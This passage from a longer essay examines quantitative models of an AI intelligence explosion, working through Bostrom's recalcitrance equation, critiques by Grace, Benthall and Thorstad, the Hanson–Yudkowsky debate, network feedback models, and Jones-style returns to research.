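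Exponential growth can still be fast enough for Bostrom's conclusion. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, so it would take a day if intelligence doubled every 2.4 hours. He thinks the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios. The equation doesn't give the doubling time, which depends entirely on k.

### Recalcitrance that falls as intelligence rises

The second case starts from a historical trend. Suppose that people supply a roughly constant effort c, and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Bostrom regards this as roughly the past rate for computer chips and software combined. Steady doubling means that the monthly gain keeps growing in proportion to I. Constant effort can produce ever larger gains only if each unit of gain takes less and less effort, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I:

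dI/dt = c/(1/I) = cI

Now let the system add its own effort, again equal to I, while recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

For large I this is close to the power law with p = 2, so it blows up. Bostrom starts the clock at the crossover, where I = c. The time from there to a level x times as high is

t = 18 × log₂(2x/(1 + x)) months

As x grows without limit, 2x/(1 + x) approaches 2, its base-2 logarithm approaches 1, and t approaches 18 months. The blow-up therefore comes exactly one old doubling time after the crossover. If capacity had been doubling every two years, the blow-up would come two years after the crossover.

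For x = 2 the formula gives 7.5 months, which agrees with the book. The next three doublings take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Bostrom says the thousandfold gain comes within 17.9 months, which is slightly too early. By the formula, the gain is about 260-fold at 17.9 months and reaches a thousandfold at 17.97 months, just over two days later.

The system's own contribution also shortens the doublings before the crossover. By the same equation, the last doubling before the crossover takes 10.5 months and the one before that takes 13.3. The doubling time stays at 18 months only while the system does a negligible share of the work.

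### Recalcitrance that rises

Bostrom presents both cases as illustrations and says that many other curves are possible. If the system's own effort dominates and is proportional to I, and recalcitrance changes as I^s, growth follows the power law with p = 1 − s. Constant recalcitrance (s = 0) then gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as any fixed power of I, intelligence blows up in finite time, and if it rises as any fixed power, growth is slower than exponential.

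The table compares five cases that start at Bostrom's crossover with the same effort and recalcitrance. Outside effort stays constant in all of them. The last three columns give the time to reach a multiple of the starting level.

| Recalcitrance | Eventual growth | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | blow-up | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | 18.0 months |
| constant | exponential | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
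| rises as √I | like t² | 12.7 months | 7.3 years | 129 years |
| rises as I | like t | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | 2,150 years |
| rises as I² | like √t | 23.5 months | 91 years | 1.1 million years |

The thousandfold gain takes 18 months in the first row and 13.5 years in the second. Both rows have the same feedback from intelligence to effort, so the 18-month explosion depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall after the crossover.

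Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) proposes a model like the table's fourth row, in which effort and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence, so the speed of progress settles at a constant and there is no explosion. Benthall thinks recalcitrance might rise because of fishing out, the tendency to make the easy improvements first. He mistakenly writes that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise eventually for diet, genetic selection and emulations, and he argues that a fast climb is possible even with a moderate rise, provided that effort grows quickly enough. In the table, however, if the system's effort is only proportional to its intelligence, even a square-root rise in recalcitrance stretches the thousandfold gain to more than a century, unless progress at the crossover is already far quicker than in Bostrom's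 example.

### One-off gains

Bostrom's main reason to expect low recalcitrance is that unused text and computers would be available to a human-level AI. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, calls the case for faster progress weak. She argues that a machine that reads at superhuman speed would probably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. Likewise, if extra hardware were cheap and useful, its developers would already have bought it. She would be surprised if such easy gains remained when a system reached human level.

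As Grace expected, AI developers now train language models on much of the public internet from the start, long before the models can do a researcher's job. A commenter on Grace's post suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so the ability to use all this text would arrive suddenly, but added that someone would then have to explain the sudden change.

Grace is also unpersuaded by Bostrom's argument about algorithms. She points out that two of his three examples are cases where people mistake low recalcitrance for high. In one, an AI has a set of specialised methods and a general reasoner, and uses whichever gives the better answer. The general reasoner can improve for years without visible effect, until it overtakes the specialised methods and the whole system suddenly starts to improve. The system was never as hard to improve as it looked, but the example gives no reason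 to expect the general reasoner itself to improve quickly. The third example is the missing insight. Grace accepts that this could happen, but she thinks it rarely does on a large scale and notes that the same could be said of any technology.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He agrees that more text and better hardware would improve an AI, but sees no reason to expect these gains to be large or lasting enough for an explosion. Humanity as a whole already has the contents of the Library of Congress, he observes, and this knowledge "has only taken us so far". He thinks the appeal to a missing insight restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

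Bostrom can reply that a one-off gain may be enough. He asks how long a machine takes to become superintelligent, which requires only a finite improvement, so the easy gains need to last only until then. If that took a thousandfold improvement, ten easy doublings would be enough, even if recalcitrance rose steeply afterwards. Ord's defence of blow-up models, that a model can be useful over a finite range, applies here too.

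The outcome then depends on the size of the stock, and Bostrom gives rough figures only for hardware. A system that runs on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. But he concedes that the first human-level AI might come from a large project that already uses expensive supercomputers, and such a project could not scale up so cheaply. The leading AI developers of the 2020s are in this position, though they may still have some overhang, because the computers that train a model can run many copies of it once training ends.

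### Limits on prediction

Benthall looks for evidence of rising recalcitrance in a single task, prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. His model predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and uses Bayes's rule to revise these probabilities as data come in. He lists four ways to improve it.

- It can do the calculation more accurately, but no better than perfectly.
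- It can do the calculation faster, but no faster than its hardware allows.
- It could start from a better prior, but the prior is whatever the system believes before any evidence, so the system has nothing to improve it with.
- It can use better data, which have no fixed limit but have to come from outside.

Benthall says that recalcitrance becomes infinite at the limit for the first two, is infinite from the beginning for the prior, and is unknown for data. He concludes that a system could not reach an intelligence explosion by changing its own algorithms, and that it would mainly need better data and faster hardware.

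The ceilings on accuracy and speed don't slow a system that is still far below them. An exact Bayesian calculation over a rich set of hypotheses is far beyond any real computer, so practical systems use approximations, and Benthall doesn't estimate how much these could improve. He shows that recalcitrance must be infinite at some point, which Bostrom accepts, but he doesn't show that it is already rising near human level.

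Benthall's argument works best against a system with fixed hardware and no new data. Bostrom's system, however, can read more and buy more computers, which are two of his three routes to improvement. Benthall replies that new data and hardware might become harder to obtain as the system grows, and that an explosion would then be very unlikely. This may be true, but it depends on the system's surroundings, which Benthall leaves out of his model. He says that his case is not decisive.

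### The 18-month doubling

Thorstad's most specific objection is to the historical trend behind Bostrom's explosion scenario. He reads the scenario as claiming that machine intelligence has doubled every 18 months and that the effort behind this stayed constant, and he thinks both claims are false.

He disputes the assumption of constant effort, citing an economic estimate that the research needed to double the capacity of computer chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection in an endnote, where he concedes that spending and staff increased, and suggests that an 18-month doubling of performance per unit of input is more plausible once software is included.

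Bostrom's R is the effort per *unit* of gain, but Thorstad measures the effort per *doubling* when he infers that recalcitrance was rising. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it rose about three-millionfold over those 43 years. A doubling at the end therefore added about three million times as much capacity as one at the start, for eighteen times the effort. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell by a factor of more than 160,000, or roughly as I^(−0.8) instead of his I^(−1). If nothing else in his scenario changes, the blow-up comes about 23 months after the crossover instead of 18. Rising research effort delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it, as in Yudkowsky's calculation from Intel's spending.

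Thorstad's objection to the other claim is stronger, because he questions whether chip capacity measures intelligence at all. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where computing power grew exponentially in each field but performance improved only linearly.

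Suppose intelligence is a score that rises by one point with each doubling of chip capacity. On that measure, recalcitrance per point did rise eighteenfold, as Thorstad says. If a system's research effort were proportional to its score, the score would eventually rise only about as fast as the logarithm of time. If effort were instead proportional to chip capacity, the same history of chips would lead to a blow-up.

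Whether performance grows linearly depends partly on the scale used to measure it, as the earlier example of Elo ratings showed, so the survey doesn't establish which calculation is right. More directly, Bostrom replies that his example ends in "speed superintelligence", so its I is best read as speed, not as skill at any one task. An AI that runs a thousand times as fast can do about a thousand times as many hours of research a year, even if its chess rating has gone up by only a few hundred points. Its effort would then be roughly proportional to its speed, as the equation assumes. Thorstad's figures show how performance depends on computing power, but they don't measure how research effort depends on it, which is the relationship the equation uses.

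But hours of thinking are not the same as quality-weighted effort. A fast but mediocre researcher may use up the ideas within its reach and gain little from another thousand hours. It may also have to wait for experiments that run no faster than before. Bostrom gives no evidence on either point.

The journal version of Thorstad's paper adds an argument from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers add data, computing power or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Errors fall as a power of these inputs, and he says that, by the leading estimates, they fall less than proportionally. This argument has the same weakness as the chess figures, because a small fall in error may or may not make a model a much better researcher. Thorstad also challenges believers in an explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially,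 and says nobody has. METR's time horizon is a later candidate, but it doesn't measure how well a system can improve AI.

Bostrom could also drop the 18-month trend, which he offers only as an illustration, but no other part of the chapter supports a *continuing* fall in recalcitrance. The unused text and hardware could lower it for a while. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort is proportional to intelligence, the argument for growing effort gives at most exponential growth. Grace sets out the chapter's reasoning in ten steps, one of which is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. She cites a page of the book for several other steps but not for this one.

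### Measuring recalcitrance independently

Grace calls the equation "true by definition". It holds for any record of effort and progress if recalcitrance is set to effort divided by the speed of progress. Bostrom likewise writes that we could calculate a system's recalcitrance if we knew the effort and the improvement it produced. Used this way, the equation can't be wrong. If effort stays the same, recalcitrance must have risen when progress slows and fallen when it speeds up.

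Physicists define electrical resistance in a similar way, as voltage divided by current. Ohm's law is the further claim that the resistance of a metal wire at a steady temperature stays the same when the voltage changes, so a single measurement can be used to predict the current at other voltages. Bostrom's equation could also be used to make predictions if a value of R measured at one level of effort held at another.

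Grace made a quick check of this kind on a different technology. Public research funding for renewable energy in OECD countries rose steeply around 1980. If recalcitrance had stayed the same, progress should have sped up too. She found surprisingly little relation between funding and several measures of progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This is weak evidence, because she had not looked further into the data and public funding is only part of the total effort, but it shows how someone could test the equation.

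For AI, a laboratory could give the same research team different amounts of time to improve copies of the same model, and compare the gains. This would measure R at one level of intelligence and show whether doubling the effort doubles the speed. Repeating the test on stronger models would show whether R rises or falls with I. The researchers would have to fix a unit of intelligence beforehand and judge the quality of the effort by something other than its results. If they counted an hour of work as twice as good whenever it produced twice the improvement, recalcitrance would always come out constant.

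Telling the first two rows of the table apart requires a record of past effort as well as past progress. Suppose capability has doubled every 18 months up to the crossover. If outside effort was constant throughout, recalcitrance was falling as 1/I, and if that continues, capability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. If outside effort also doubled every 18 months, recalcitrance was constant. If outside effort then stops growing at the crossover and recalcitrance stays the same, a thousandfold gain takes 13.5 years.

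## One project's effort against the world's

Bostrom's equation gives different results depending on whose effort goes into the numerator. The examples so far lumped all outside effort into one quantity, c. Bostrom himself divides optimization power by its source:

O = system's effort + project's effort + world's effort

The system's effort is the design work that an AI does on itself or its successor. The project's effort comes from the people and computers developing the AI. The world's effort is the part of everyone else's work that the project can use, such as published research and better chips. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of each gain, stays in the denominator.

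Only effort that helps improve the project's own system counts. A thousand researchers improving a rival's model add nothing unless the project can buy, read or copy their results. A project can therefore contribute more to its own system than the rest of the world does, even if the world has far more talent. Bostrom mentions the Manhattan Project as a rare project that had more relevant talent than everyone else combined. It brought many of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos.

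At the crossover, the system's effort overtakes the other two terms combined. A system may also have other work to do, so Benthall lets it put only a fixed fraction q of its intelligence into improving itself. Total effort is then qI + c, and the crossover comes at I = c/q. With constant recalcitrance k, growth eventually becomes exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69k/q. An AI that spends nine tenths of its time serving customers must therefore be ten times as intelligent as one that works only on itself to reach the crossover, and its eventual doubling time is ten times as long.

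The crossover depends on shares of effort, so a project can get closer to it while slowing down. Suppose the system contributes 10 units of effort, its project 20 and the world 70. If the project cuts itself off from the world, the system's share rises from 10% to 33%, and the system only has to slightly more than double its effort to supply most of the total. But total effort falls from 100 units to 30, and progress is 70% slower.

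### From one percent to half

Suppose a system now supplies 1% of the effort that goes into improving it. Everyone else supplies 99 times as much, so the system's effort must double about 6.6 times to match theirs, or more if outside effort is also growing. The table assumes the system's effort doubles every six months.

| Outside effort | Doublings to the crossover | Time |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 6.6 | 3.3 years |
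| doubles every 24 months | 8.8 | 4.4 years |
| doubles every 12 months | 13.3 | 6.6 years |
| doubles every 6 months | never | never |

The table takes the system's growth as given, but in Bostrom's equation outside effort also makes the system grow. In his explosion scenario, recalcitrance falls as 1/I, and constant outside effort alone would double capability every 18 months. A system that starts at 1% then reaches the crossover after eight and a half years and blows up 18 months later. If outside effort also doubles every 18 months, the system needs 9.4 doublings to reach the crossover instead of 6.6, but the added effort makes it grow faster, so it gets there in about four years and blows up less than three months later.

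Katja Grace noted that if people keep getting better tools, an AI could pass Bostrom's mark for strong superintelligence and still depend mainly on others for its improvement. Bostrom measures superintelligence against humanity as it was in 2014, while the crossover depends on what the world contributes at the time.

She used Google to illustrate how far most organisations are from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working time, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their working time. The next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. To be close to the crossover, Google would have to supply nearly everything its employees rely on, so that a 10% improvement in its products made them almost 10% more productive.

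### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republishes blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued over whether one small project could outgrow everyone else. The debate began years before Bostrom's book but is largely about the relative size of his three terms.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. Tools often help improve other tools, and sometimes a set of them improves together very quickly. He thinks these bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to start such a burst and keep the results to itself. It will use each improvement to make the next, and enter other industries only when its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even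 a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

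On this view, the world's effort is hard to replace, and a project's rivals benefit from it too. Hanson listed conditions that keep the best competitor close to the rest, including leaks of information, shared technical standards, and firms buying inputs from one another, so that one firm's gains also benefit its suppliers. He believes that information leaked much more easily in the transitions to farming and industry than in earlier ones, and that this is the main reason no single group took everything.

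Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage, where past wins help bring further ones, explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart shared with fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

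Neither precedent settles the question. Engelbart's tools sped up writing and communication, which are only part of inventing new tools, so his feedback loop was probably weak for the same reason as Google's. His failure is good evidence against a takeover by a small team with better office software, but weak evidence about an AI that does most of the research itself. Human brains are an equally poor test. Chimpanzees could not copy human genes or trade for them, so human dominance fits both Hanson's explanation, that the advantage did not leak to rivals, and Yudkowsky's, that the feedback was strong.

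Hanson later raised the same objection to Bostrom's scenario. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but if this feedback is nearly as strong outside a project as inside it, the project gains little advantage over others. A project could prevent copying by isolating itself, but it would give up revenue that might have helped it grow.

Much of the disagreement is about how long a project takes to turn one gain into the next, compared with how long outsiders take to obtain the first. If outsiders are quicker, the project has no private gains to compound, but if it completes many rounds before they copy its first gain, it can be far ahead by then.

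### Trading or working alone

Ben Hoffman adds a condition in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. For one project to outpace the rest of the world by improving itself, self-improvement must be both fast and faster than its other routes to progress. Suppose an isolated AI doubles its capability every year, while a similar AI that sells its services and buys what it needs doubles every eight months. After four years the isolated AI is 16 times as capable as at the start, but it has fallen behind the other, which is 64 times as capable.

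Hoffman's model has two inputs. The AI designs its own software, S, and buys its hardware, H. Its intelligence is

I = S^α H^β

At each moment, the AI divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware. If hardware has a fixed price, the best share for software is α/(α + β), whatever that price is. An AI for which the two inputs matter equally (α = β) should spend half its effort earning money through trade and half on software improvements that rivals cannot buy.

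If the AI follows this rule, software and hardware grow in proportion, and software growth follows the power law with p = α + β. If it stops trading and keeps the hardware it has, p falls to α.

| α and β | With trade | With fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each | exponential | slow, like t² |
| 0.8 each | blow-up | slow, like t⁵ |
| 1 each | blow-up | exponential |
| 1.2 each | blow-up | blow-up |

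In the first three rows, isolation changes the kind of growth as well as its speed. In the model, an AI that trades can buy any amount of hardware at the same price, but buying a large part of the world's chips would push the price up. The project's growth would then depend on how fast the chip industry could expand.

Hoffman argues that if projects share their algorithms or license them for a fee, anyone can assemble a leading AI as soon as it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If projects keep their algorithms secret, the leader may at some point have a substantial advantage over its nearest rival.

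### When a head start grows

Even under complete secrecy, a leader's percentage lead widens only if the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Suppose two projects exchange nothing and both follow the power law with k = 0.7 a year, but one starts 10% ahead. After five years, its lead has shrunk to 6% with p = 0.8, stayed at 10% with p = 1, and grown to 38% with p = 1.2. In the last case, the leader's growth curve blows up seven weeks before its rival's.

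Burtsev extends his model to several research groups that learn from one another. Each group has its own reproduction number and a cross-feedback number for every other group, which is how many further units of gain it makes as a result of one unit made by that other group. He arranges these numbers in a matrix. The reproduction number of the whole network is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest factor by which each round of feedback can keep multiplying a gain.

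Suppose two laboratories each have a feedback of 0.7 from their own gains, and a cross-feedback of 0.4 in each direction. Neither can sustain amplification alone, because each unit of gain leads to only 0.7 more, but together they can. The table tracks one unit of gain that starts in laboratory A.

| Round | New gain in A | New gain in B | Total | A's gain minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
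| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.03 |

The total rises by 10% a round, so the pair's reproduction number is 1.1. The difference between the laboratories shrinks by 70% a round. The discovery therefore sets off growing gains for the pair but gives A only a brief lead.

For two similar laboratories, the pair's number is own feedback plus cross-feedback, and the number for one laboratory's lead over the other is own feedback minus cross-feedback. A lead grows only if its number exceeds 1. With cross-feedback of 0.4, a laboratory's own feedback would have to be above 1.4, twice the figure in the example. The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute can be restated in these terms, with Hanson expecting cross-feedback to be large compared with own feedback and Yudkowsky expecting the reverse.

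Secrecy can also stop the amplification. Suppose A goes on learning from B but publishes nothing, so that B's feedback from A falls to zero. A keeps its discoveries but loses the improvements B would have built on them, and the pair's number drops from 1.1 to 0.7. If a quarter of the original flow still leaks out, the number is 0.9.

Burtsev also simulates three larger networks. The table shows how long the first member of each network takes to reach Burtsev's thresholds for AGI and superintelligence.

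| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Time to AGI | AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 4.5 years |

Among the closed laboratories, the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, the laboratories share little, and their capabilities gradually diverge. In the open ecosystem, every member's reproduction number is below 1, but improvements circulate freely. The open ecosystem has the least research effort but gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest. The blocs put in the most effort and reach AGI first, but are slower to get from there to superintelligence.

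Burtsev chose all of these values for illustration. The table shows that an open network with less effort *can* be faster if the cross-feedback is strong enough, but not how much of the open ecosystem's speed comes from sharing, because the networks also differ in effort, delay and feedback.

### How fast rivals catch up

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, on an index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

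The lag is longer for some skills. According to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. They were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, on which the models' scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. A general index could therefore understate the lag in the skills that matter most for AI research.

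Forethought estimated in 2025 that one to two years pass between one frontier model and the next, and Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. The general lag of four months is shorter than either figure, so rivals match a released model's general capability before its developer completes another round of the feedback loop. This supports Hanson's view for now. The support is weaker for cyber skills and furniture assembly, where the lag of six to seven months is shorter than Forethought's figure but not Burtsev's.

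Faster loops could reverse the comparison for general capability too. Suppose each generation improves capability by 50%. If a generation takes six months, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.3 times as capable as its nearest rival. If a generation takes one month, the same lead spans four generations and makes the leader five times as capable. The lag might shrink if rivals used AI to catch up faster, but not necessarily as quickly as the time per generation.

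In a blow-up, even a constant lag eventually gives the leader an enormous advantage. In Bostrom's explosion scenario, for example, the leader would eventually gain such an advantage over a follower on the same curve four months behind.

| Leader's time since the crossover | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 1.8 |
| 17 months | 5.4 |
| 17.9 months | 44 |

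For most of this period, the follower would seem to keep up. A measured lag of four months is good evidence that no developer has pulled away yet, but it doesn't rule out that one will pull away once growth speeds up.

The lag also doesn't measure cross-feedback directly. Open-weight developers may catch up by copying, by reading published work or by making the same discoveries themselves, and only the first two are transfers from the leader. The pair's amplification also depends on how much the leader learns in return, which the lag doesn't show. Comparisons of released models miss any system that a laboratory is using privately. If a laboratory uses a system for three months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after release, the laboratory's researchers have had a seven-month advantage.

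### What a laboratory's own systems contribute

Locating a laboratory relative to the crossover requires knowing what share of the effort its own systems supply. Counting the code its AI writes or the experiments it runs doesn't give that share. An AI might write 90% of a project's code while people make nearly all the decisions that determine whether the code is useful. In Grace's example, the relevant quantity was how much faster the improved search engine made the employees work, which a count of their searches wouldn't measure.

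Burtsev draws a similar distinction. Existing tests measure how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering or reproduce published research, but they do not yet measure how much an improvement in research ability speeds up later AI development. Newer proposals would track how widely laboratories adopt AI, how researchers spend their time, and the effect on their progress. The effect on progress comes closest to the system's term in Bostrom's sum.

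Even an accurate figure wouldn't show whether the laboratory could pull ahead of its rivals. If its staff could do almost as well with a rival's model, AI would bring a large benefit, but nearly everyone would share it. A laboratory could test this by giving some of its research teams its newest private system and others the best system available outside, with the same computing power and similar projects. If the first group made 50% more progress, the laboratory would have a large private gain to reinvest, but if it made only 2% more, the gain would be small even if AI did most of the work in both groups.

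## The research-economics equation and its returns condition

When a laboratory reinvests a gain in its own AI, progress speeds up only if the gain adds more research effort than the next improvement requires. Economists were comparing research effort with the difficulty of new ideas long before anyone modelled AI this way. Many recent models of the software feedback loop start from the equation in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones (1995):

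dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers pursuing the same idea or spending time coordinating, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.52 if λ is 0.6.

The exponent β reflects the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, known as fishing out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is constant, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29%.

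Jones was correcting an earlier model by Paul Romer, in which β is effectively zero. In Romer's model, the growth rate rises with the number of researchers, so countries that kept hiring more of them should have seen their growth speed up. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. In his version, a fixed number of researchers produces a power law with p = 1 − β, so growth is slow but unbounded. With β = 0.5, the equation has the same form as the slow row in the table of outcomes. The growth rate can stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

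### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for a positive β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cited against Bostrom comes from their paper. They estimate that research productivity for the United States as a whole halves every 13 years (quoted in Warsh, *The great productivity stagnation*).

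Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find under Bloom and colleagues' specification, but questions the use of that specification as the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues count *percentage* gains, which can shrink while absolute gains grow, as in the slow row. Percentages are the right measure for a feedback loop, because its outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows by a large enough percentage to offset the rising difficulty.

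### Closing the loop

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Training a model to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, so by that measure A rose 700-fold. If the computing power needed to *run* an AI researcher falls in the same proportion, a fixed stock of computers C supplies

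L = CA

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large L could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a researcher a day. The computers could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If algorithms became twice as efficient, the same computers could do the work of 40 million researchers.

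Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the power law with

p = 1 + λ − β

Efficiency gains add λ to the exponent by enlarging the workforce, and β takes some away because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth blows up if λ is greater than β. Most economists state the same condition as a ratio, the returns to research:

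r = λ/β > 1

Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec closed the loop in this way much earlier, for computer hardware. The derivation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then p is 1.1 and r is 1.2. When A doubles, the workforce also doubles, but keeping the growth rate steady requires only 2^(β/λ), or 1.78, times as many researchers. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.1, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the doubling time falls to six months after ten doublings, or about seven and a half years, and A becomes infinite after about 15 years. If λ were 0.4 instead, r would be 0.8, p would be 0.9, and each doubling would take 7% longer than the last.

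### Two numbers called r

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different numbers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is p, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. The conversion is

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. They imply different rates of acceleration, because the rate also depends on β.

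| λ | β | r = λ/β | p = 1 + λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 93% |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.16 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 93% |

In the worked example, mistaking the ratio of 1.2 for the exponent would give a predicted blow-up time of less than eight years instead of 15.

r and p are the same kind of exponent on different scales. Let Q = A^β. Then dQ/dt is proportional to Q^(λ/β), a power law with exponent r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that Q increases in step with cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work. So r describes how growth responds to accumulated research, while p describes how it responds to efficiency. This fits the definition in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025),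 where r is the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. In Jones's equation, that number equals λ/β when research effort grows at a steady rate.

### Harder ideas and faster progress together

The findings of Bloom and colleagues don't rule out an explosion. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β is below λ.

In the worked example, ten doublings of A multiply the workforce by 1,024. Duplicated work cuts the growth rate per researcher by a factor of 16, and harder ideas cut it by a further factor of 32. Each researcher therefore contributes 1/512 as much growth as at the start, a 99.8% fall in research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it. But because there are 1,024 times as many researchers, the overall growth rate doubles.

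Cunningham and colleagues describe this as two feedback loops whose strengths add up. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, with an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.5 in the example. The second works through AI's contribution to research, with an elasticity of 0.6. Each elasticity is below 1, but they sum to 1.1. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) likewise find that automating research can offset diminishing returns to ideas.

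The second loop reaches full strength only when AI does all the research. Suppose people and AI are interchangeable and AI supplies a share a of the labour. A 1% rise in A then adds only a% to the workforce, and the combined elasticity is 1 − β + λa. With the number of people fixed, growth accelerates once a exceeds β/λ, which is 1/r. In the example, AI would have to supply more than 83% of the labour. Bostrom's crossover, where the system supplies half the effort, would be enough only if r were at least 2.

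Falling research productivity is also compatible with very different values of r. Tadepalli shows that if technology and research effort both grew at steady rates over some period, r is technology's growth rate divided by that of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same comparison for AI software. Research effort on computer chips rose eighteenfold over 43 years, which is 4.2 doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, so r was about 5. For the American economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years, so r is about 0.4. Research productivity fell in both cases, but only the chip figure meets the returns condition.

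These are rough calculations, and even the chip figure doesn't show that a closed loop would explode. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues count all research spending, including equipment, and that r is lower if only labour increases. They also warn that economists have tested equations like Jones's against growth of a few percent a year. The worked example holds only if λ and β stay the same while the workforce grows a thousandfold in under eight years.

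The loop from technology to labour can also break. Forethought gives human population as a historical example of r above 1. More people meant more farmers and more inventors, whose better farming methods could feed still more people. By its figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings, reaching 6.4 billion in 2000. Growth has slowed since, largely because people in richer countries have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but the population no longer grew in proportion.

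### More researchers or better ones

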